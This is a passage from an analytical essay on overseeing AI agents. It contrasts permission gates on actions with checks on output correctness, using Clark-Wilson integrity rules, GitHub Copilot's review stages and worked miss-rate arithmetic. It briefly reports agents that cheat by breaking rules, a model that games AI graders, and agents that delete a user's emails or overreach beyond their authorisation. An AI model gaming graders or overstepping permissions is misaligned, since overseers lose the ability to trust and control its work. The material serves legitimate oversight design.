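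Some kinds of research are harder to evaluate than others. Carlsmith thinks experiments on existing models resemble other empirical science, where researchers can repeat a result or test its predictions. Conceptual research is harder to judge. An example is working out whether a method that works on today's models would still work on one that could recognise and defeat the test. Nobody can yet run the decisive experiment, and experts disagree about what good work looks like.

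He thinks automating the experimental work first could be a way forward. Models could help develop better ways to evaluate research, such as methods for examining a model's internal workings, which people could then apply to conceptual questions. This order seems sensible, but it works only if people judge the early experiments correctly, because a mistaken result about how to evaluate research could make later mistakes look sound.

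Some evidence from ordinary work supports Wentworth's worry. People accept nonexistent references and wrong diagnoses, and tests pass code that maintainers would reject. But researchers found all these failures by comparing the work with a known fact or an expert's judgement. Conceptual safety research may allow no such comparison, so we can't use these failures to estimate how often such research would go wrong.

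Vaid's agents also don't fit neatly on either side of the dispute. They broke an explicit rule, so their cheating was more than an honest mistake, but nothing suggests they were pursuing a long-term plan against their operators. Safety research by teams of agents could have the same weakness if an automated grader accepts one shortcut. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, sees a related tendency in GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he writes that the model appears very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

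Wentworth is right that containment doesn't correct an honest mistake. But whether companies should spend less on containment also depends on how likely each danger is and how far additional work would reduce it.

### Counting losses where they begin

A company that uses agents could gather evidence on the everyday version of this dispute by recording, for a year, every loss that involved an agent and asking whether it would still have happened if everyone had discarded the agent's output. Emily would still have lost her emails, so her loss came from execution. The sales manager would not have bought the extra stock, so her loss came from reliance. If an agent places an order using its own wrong total, the company should record the loss under both causes, because either a gate or an output check might have prevented it.

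The comparison has to use data from the same organisations, because a bank with strict gates and a software company with none would have different losses even if their agents were identical. Each organisation would also need to record what it spends on gates and on output checks, since few execution losses may just mean that its gates work.

A company that relied on simple incident reports would probably favour gates, because people notice a deleted database sooner than a wrong forecast. Suppose its reports show €60,000 of losses from execution and €45,000 from reliance. If staff detect 90 per cent of execution losses by value but only 10 per cent of reliance losses, the true losses are about €67,000 and €450,000. To estimate the detection rates, the company could pick several hundred finished outputs at random, have specialists check them months later, and trace what people did with the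 wrong ones. Auditors would check a random sample of action logs and trace the effects of any errors in the same way.

Even with accurate totals, the company wouldn't know where to spend the next hour of oversight, because some losses take less work to prevent than others. It could randomly assign some teams extra time to review actions and others the same extra time to check outputs, then compare their total losses. It should then move effort towards output checks or strengthen its gates on actions, depending on which teams lost less. Rare disasters could still distort the result, so several companies would need to pool their records.

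AI companies can't judge agents' safety research by waiting to count disasters. They could instead give agents research questions that later experiments have settled, using models that haven't seen the answers. Experts would review the agents' papers alongside others in which researchers had deliberately inserted errors. Comparing how often the reviewers miss the two kinds of error would show whether honest mistakes get past them as easily as sabotage does. Researchers would still need to estimate how often models produce each kind of error, and the results might differ for conceptual questions that no experiment has settled.

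## Should separate checks answer the two questions?

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney compared military with commercial computer security. Military systems mainly kept secrets from people without clearance, while companies worried more about fraud and error. The person who corrupts a company's accounts is often a clerk who is allowed to open them. Clark and Wilson concluded that a system has to control what authorised users can do to the data, as well as who gets access. Their paper prompted a workshop on data integrity that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

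### Who may run a procedure and whether the procedure is sound

In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change the ledger only by running approved procedures, such as one that pays an invoice.

Their enforcement rules cover who may run which procedure on which data. The system identifies each user and keeps a list of permitted combinations, so a clerk might be able to run the payment procedure on the supplier accounts but not on the payroll. Applying these rules requires no knowledge of accounting, so software can do it.

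Their certification rules cover what people must establish about the procedures. If the books are valid before a payment, they must be valid afterwards, so the procedure has to take the same amount off the bank balance as off the debt to the supplier. A procedure that accepts information from outside must turn it into valid data or reject it. Each procedure must keep a log that lets an auditor reconstruct what happened.

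This is close to the division between permission and correctness, except that people certify a procedure once and rely on it for every run. That works for a payroll program, which does much the same thing each month. An agent makes up its own procedure for each task, so nobody can certify the procedure in advance. A company can either limit the agent to supplying the input for certified procedures or check each piece of its work.

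Clark and Wilson also required separation of duties. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it, and a company should divide a sensitive transaction among several people. If one employee orders goods, another records the delivery and a third approves the payment, nobody can pay an invented supplier without help. The arrangement fails if the employees collude, and it does little to catch some honest mistakes. When the sales manager ordered too much stock, the warehouse could correctly record that all of it had arrived.

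### Checking before or after the work runs

A check before an action can prevent harm but can examine only the request, while a later check can examine what happened but may come too late to prevent harm. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) find this trade-off throughout the existing safeguards for agents.

In the clean-up script example, the loss from a bad script is 5 if staff restore the database and 1,000 if nobody notices the error. Suppose a reviewer who reads the script before it runs catches 60 per cent of bad scripts, while one who examines the database afterwards catches 90 per cent. The average loss from a bad script is then 400 with the early check and 104.5 with the late one, so the company should run the script first and check the result before anyone uses the database. If nobody can reverse the script's effects, the loss from every bad script is 1,000 even with the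 late check. The company then has to check before running the script, even though the early reviewer misses more bad scripts.

It isn't always obvious which actions people can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- Somebody has a complete record of the earlier state.
- The principal can put that state back without anyone else's help.
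- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

They grade the tools that agents use from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, the strictest class, for tools that do things like send content to outsiders. Any tool the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. Of the 203 tools in their registry that do more than read, 115 are R4. The grades are drafts. When Sufi rated 148 tools with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the registry and 67 were higher. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could repair it, so a company will probably have to answer those questions for its own systems.

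Undoing an action can itself do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what another person had written since. A method for merging the two versions kept the later work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and did not proceed when they overlapped.

Several designs try to let agents undo their actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions so that a separate agent can reverse them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order after a failure. Compensation is weaker than restoration, since a customer who gets a refund has still been without the money. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use on the next one. *Revisable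 by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back an agent's context but only partly roll back its effects on the outside world.

Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, uses both orders within one task. The agent edits files in a temporary copy, while its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the whole task, including what information went into each message and whether the agent had authority to send it. If the task passes, Cordon keeps the edits and releases the messages. Otherwise, it discards both. The irreversible step still comes after the check, but the check now covers finished work. This works less well when an agent needs a supplier's reply before it can continue, because it has to send its email before the task is finished.

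### One code change, from sandbox to release

Under GitHub's rules for its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, a single piece of work can pass through both kinds of check. Suppose a developer asks the agent to correct a rounding error in a billing program. The table follows the default rules in GitHub's documentation up to the merge, when the change joins the shared code. The developer's company decides on the release.

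| Stage | Question | Who or what answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | May the agent take this step? | Limits set in advance, including a firewall and a single branch the agent can write to |
| Automatic checks | Does the code have known kinds of security fault? | Scanning tools and Copilot's code reviewer |
| Start of the tests | May this code run where it could reach secrets? | A person with write access to the project |
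| Test results | Does the code do what the tests require? | The tests |
| Review | Is the change right and good enough? | A person other than the one who asked for it |
| Merge | May the change join the shared code? | A person, since the agent can't merge |
| Release | May this version send real bills, and are the bills right? | The company |

The two questions are closest together in testing. Running tests checks the agent's output, but starting them is also an action, because the automated jobs that run them may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* therefore tells developers to inspect the change before approving these jobs to run, and to be especially careful if it alters the jobs themselves. Waiting for approval also delays the test results. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to skip this approval, according to GitHub's *Optionally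 skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Skipping it is reasonable if a project's tests can't access anything valuable.

The review stage follows Clark and Wilson's separation of duties. If a project requires approvals, a developer who asks the agent for a code change can't approve that change.

The separation is weaker when a model is the reviewer. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's code reviewer to pull requests written by Copilot's own coding agent. By default, the review is only a comment, but since September administrators have been able to count Copilot's approval towards the required number of approvals (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). They can limit this to certain files, and the approval lapses if anyone adds new code. A company that accepted such approvals for the agent's own changes would have a nominally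 separate reviewer, but the writer and the reviewer might well miss the same bugs. A person would still have to merge the change, though perhaps without reading it closely.

Passing every test doesn't give a change permission to serve customers. In *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, Creadore (2026) gives each new version of an agent system one of four possible states: candidate, qualified, reviewed or active. A good test score can help a candidate qualify but can't make it active. Creadore also records an action as "uncertain" when nobody knows whether it took effect. For example, if the command to release the billing program times out, the new version may or may not be running. The company should inspect the live service before trying again.

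Companies often release a new version in stages, so that a fault reaches only a few customers at first. Suppose the billing program has 100,000 customers and the new version gets one bill in 2,000 wrong. If the company starts with 1 per cent of customers, the chance that at least one of those 1,000 bills is wrong is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

At 10 per cent of customers, it is about 0.993. A first stage with no reported errors is therefore weak evidence that the program works, and even at the next stage somebody has to notice the wrong bills. Going back to the old version would stop new errors but not recall bills customers had already received.

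For this program, the company would do better to have the new version calculate all 100,000 bills without sending any, and compare them with the old version's. Calculating a bill is easy to undo, so the company can do that first and wait to send the bills until somebody has examined the differences.

### Why the two miss rates do not multiply

Suppose an action reviewer misses 11 per cent of the faults it could catch, and an output check misses 30 per cent of those it could catch. The first figure is about the share of plainly dangerous commands that auto mode missed in Anthropic's trial. Multiplying the two rates, which gives 3.3 per cent of faults escaping, would be right only if both checks could catch every fault. An output check couldn't catch the deletion of Emily's emails, because it doesn't appear in her list of suggestions, and an action reviewer couldn't catch the sales agent's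 fault, because the agent did nothing that the reviewer should have refused.

In an invented set of 100 faults, 40 show only in the agent's conduct, 50 only in its output and 10 in both.

| Where the fault shows | Faults | Share missed | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in conduct | 40 | 11% | 4.4 |
| Only in output | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| In both | 10 | 11% × 30% = 3.3% | 0.33 |
| All | 100 | | 19.7 |

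About 20 faults escape, six times as many as multiplication gives. Multiplication assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but that assumption has little effect here. If the output check missed every shared fault that the action reviewer missed, 1.1 shared faults would escape instead of 0.33, and the total would rise only to 20.5.

The table also helps a company decide which check to add. A second output check with the same miss rate and unrelated mistakes would let through only 9 per cent of the output faults, reducing the total to about 9. On the same assumptions, a second action reviewer would reduce it only to about 15.5, even though action reviewers are more accurate in this example. With different numbers, a second action reviewer could easily be the better addition. To use this method, a company has to know where its faults show, and it can't learn that from a single accuracy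 figure for each check.

### One judge or two

A single judge that examined both the log and the finished work could in principle catch all 100 faults. If it missed 15 per cent, 15 would escape, fewer than with the two separate checks. At a miss rate of 19.7 per cent, the two approaches would let through the same number. A single judge might also cost less, since it would read the request and the agent's steps once instead of twice.

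Supporters of a combined judge can also argue that it has more information, which helps it catch violations that appear only over several steps. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent summarises logs that contain a secret key, then prepares a message to the on-call engineers that may reveal the key. They tested their system, Cordon, on 45 risky tasks that used several tools. It prevented a forbidden effect in all 45, while adapted versions of existing safeguards did so in 14. The researchers designed Cordon for multi-step problems and adapted the other safeguards themselves, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

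These results show that context helps, but a gate can use more context without judging the quality of the work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs through a gate that tracks whether the agent has read any data and, if it has, requires approval before the agent contacts an unapproved destination. The gate would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular step. A simpler rule, which required approval for everything except reading, would have done so in 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the simpler rule would have made about 1,900 approval requests, and the gate only nine more. All 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

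It is also uncertain whether separate checks save money. In a pilot of 12 tasks, Creadore added a layer of planning, verification and recovery to an agent. The agent passed 17 of 36 trials both with and without the layer, but used 37 per cent more input text and 51 per cent more output with it. The pilot was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the same model did the work and verified it. But Cordon reduced the text its agents processed by 24 to 28 per cent, so extra checking doesn't always make a run more expensive.

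A practical objection to combining the judges is that information that helps one judgement can make the other worse. Anthropic's action reviewer became worse at catching overreach when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its tools, but checking the sales total requires opening the spreadsheets. The two decisions also come at different times. The action reviewer has to answer before the agent can continue, while an accountant could spend an hour on the total once it is finished.

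A combined judge might also trade one question off against the other. Suppose a judge gives Emily's agent 10 out of 10 for its list and 4 out of 10 for its conduct, and passes anything with an average of at least 6. The agent passes with 7, even though it deleted emails without permission. Codex's reviewer made a similar trade when it approved actions because they would do little harm, even though it considered them poorly authorised.

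Separate reviewers also make responsibility clearer. Emily can say whether her agent had permission to delete her emails, and any competent accountant can say whether the sales total is right. OpenAI argues for a separate action reviewer because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat approval as an obstacle. The same argument applies to output checks. In GitHub's products, a model evaluates Copilot's requests to run commands, read files or open web pages, and sends the user any that are not clearly safe. GitHub (2026) offers this check separately from Copilot's code review.

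It seems best to share the evidence but keep the verdicts separate. Ordinary software can record what the agent did and where its data came from, and give each reviewer the relevant parts. Both verdicts should have to be positive, and they should not be averaged. A company that can afford only one model can still ask it the two questions in separate sessions. A fair test would compare one judge answering both questions with two judges answering one each, using the same recorded runs and the same computing budget.

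### Whether one check makes people careless about the other

A developer who sees that a reviewer approved every action may read the code less carefully. The table of 100 faults leaves out this effect, since it keeps each check's miss rate fixed whatever the other check finds.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, careful code review did not extend to careful approval of actions, although a survey can't show whether one habit caused the other. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which developers who found an agent's code hard to review sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Other research they cite found that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else, so a second check might simply use up attention. On the other hand, somebody who has just found an unauthorised deletion may become suspicious of everything else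 the agent did.

A good result on one question isn't a reason to check the other less carefully, since agents in AuthorizationBench overreached about as often whether or not they completed their tasks.

An experiment could measure the effect without deceiving anyone. Researchers would collect runs in which every action was authorised and plant one fault in the finished code. They would tell a random half of the reviewers, truthfully, that the agent's actions had passed review, and tell the others nothing about the actions. The difference in how many faults the two groups found would be the effect of the reassurance. To test the reverse, the researchers would use runs with correct code and one unauthorised action in the log, and tell half of the reviewers that the code had passed. Each reviewer should also see some faultless runs so the researchers can count false alarms.

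To detect a fall in the catch rate from 70 to 60 per cent, by the usual statistical standards, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353

reviewers, if each sees one planted fault. The four groups come to about 1,400 people. In another group, reviewers could check the actions themselves before they read the code. If they did worse than reviewers who were merely told about the actions, tiredness would be a more likely explanation than reassurance.

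If the experiment found a fall of that size in how well people checked the code, the output check would miss 40 per cent instead of 30, and about 25 of the 100 faults would escape instead of 20. Without the action reviewer, 58 would escape even if the people checking the output were fully attentive. The action reviewer would still be worth having unless the faults that show only in the output did more than seven times as much harm as the others. The company could also avoid much of the problem by hiding the result of the action review until the person reading the code has recorded a verdict.
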